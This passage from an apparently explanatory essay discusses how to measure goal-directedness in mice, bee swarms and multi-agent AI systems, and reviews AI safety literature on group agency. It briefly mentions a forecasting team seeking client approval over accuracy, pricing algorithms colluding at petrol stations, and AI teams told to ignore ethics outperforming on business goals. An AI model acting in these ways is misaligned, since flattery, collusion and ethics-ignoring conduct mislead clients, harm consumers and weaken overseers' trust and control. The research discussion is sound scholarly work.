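One example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The model's average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

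The same calculation works for a whole colony. On Appledore Island, swarms choosing among five boxes picked the best one in four of five trials. If the proposed goal is to occupy that box, the score is about 0.83 out of a possible 1.61. Calculating the score doesn't require examining any scouts, but five trials give only a rough estimate.

The score does not show whether the system has a goal in any stronger sense. A ball in a bowl always rolls downhill, so if an analyst treats its direction as a choice and a low position as its goal, the ball scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. A system that always avoids the proposed goal also gets the maximum score.

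The analyst's choice of variables matters just as much. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system without randomness gets the top score if the proposed goal can be about its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. For a team, the analyst has to decide whether to count all the messages as the team's choices or only the final report. The score also describes behaviour in only one set of conditions. A team that seems to seek accurate forecasts may instead seek its client's approval, and the two goals lead to different behaviour only when the client wants to hear something false.

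Later work took up some of these problems. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that a low score may reflect a lack of ability, so it measures a model's abilities on small subtasks and tests whether the model uses them fully in a larger one. In a hypothetical case, a model that completes each of two steps 90 per cent of the time when tested separately should complete both about 81 per cent of the time. If it completes both only 50 per cent of the time, lack of ability does not explain the difference. Most of the models in the study fell short like this. In a team, poor communication could cause the same shortfall even if every member was trying hard.

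Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might have the goal of getting that piece, any cheese, or just food. With two mice, each may base its choice on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest studying how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations of many agents.

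Their objection shows that a score always depends on a description the analyst has chosen, but not that all descriptions are equally good. An experimenter can narrow down the descriptions by offering bread to the mouse, much as Seeley's group did by swapping the volumes of two nest boxes.

### Services, markets and group agents

Researchers in AI safety disagree about how important the goals of whole systems will be. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind that maximizes utility. In his alternative, very broad abilities come from many services that each perform particular tasks. Such a system can supply agents as one kind of product, but progress does not require them. His argument shows that a system can be highly capable without being one agent, but it does not guarantee that the services will remain separate in their effects once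 people connect them.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) starts from a similar picture and emphasizes the dangers. General intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none general on its own. They might form group agents, as people do in companies, or interact as traders do in a market, where prices combine information that no single trader has. Either group could do things that none of its members could do alone, but only the company is designed to act as a unit.

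*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists emergent agency as one of seven factors that can contribute to them. One of its cases is collusion between pricing algorithms at German petrol stations. A station that accepted a loss whenever this earned the group more would be better evidence that the algorithms had become one agent than high prices at every station. High prices would not be enough to show this, because each algorithm might have learned what was most profitable for its own station.

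*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies social dilemmas, in which agents that each serve their own user competently can leave all the users worse off. A group that acted as one agent on its users' behalf would avoid that outcome, so this failure suggests too little collective agency rather than too much.

### Limits of the comparison with insects

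Natural selection has acted on whole honeybee colonies for millions of years. AI systems come about in several ways, and some resemble a colony much more than others.

The closest match to an insect colony is an AI system whose parts learn together from one result, as the actor and critic do, so training adjusts each part according to how the whole system performs.

Developers can have a similar effect when they try several teams and keep the best. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of their consultancy and found that teams with more agents told to ignore ethics did better on business goals. A developer who kept only the most profitable teams would therefore tend to select less ethical ones, perhaps without noticing. This kind of search covers far fewer variants than evolution does, but it can be done in days.

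The comparison with social insect colonies is weakest when agents that belong to different people meet online. Nothing has shaped these agents to produce a common result, and their users may want opposite things. Any goal the agents came to share would need a separate explanation, such as a payment scheme that rewarded them jointly.

The components of AI systems also differ from individual insects. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts swarms of many simple agents with systems of a few complex ones, and most teams of language models are of the second kind. Unlike a scout, which cannot represent the colony's whole decision, a language model can read a description of its entire team, write a plan for it and persuade the others to follow. One component of an AI system can therefore hold the goal of the whole system, so inspecting the components is more worthwhile than it would be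 in a colony. Copies of one model also tend to make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among scouts that inspected a cavity independently.

Experiments could help locate a goal. A researcher could replace one model at a time, rewrite the planner's instructions or clear the shared files, and see which change redirects the system. If only changing the planner's instructions redirects it, the goal probably came from them. If no single replacement does, the goal may belong to the system as a whole. But lock-in could produce the same result, as it does when a few outsiders fail to change an established name. To distinguish the two, the researcher would have to block the system's usual route to the result and check whether it finds another.
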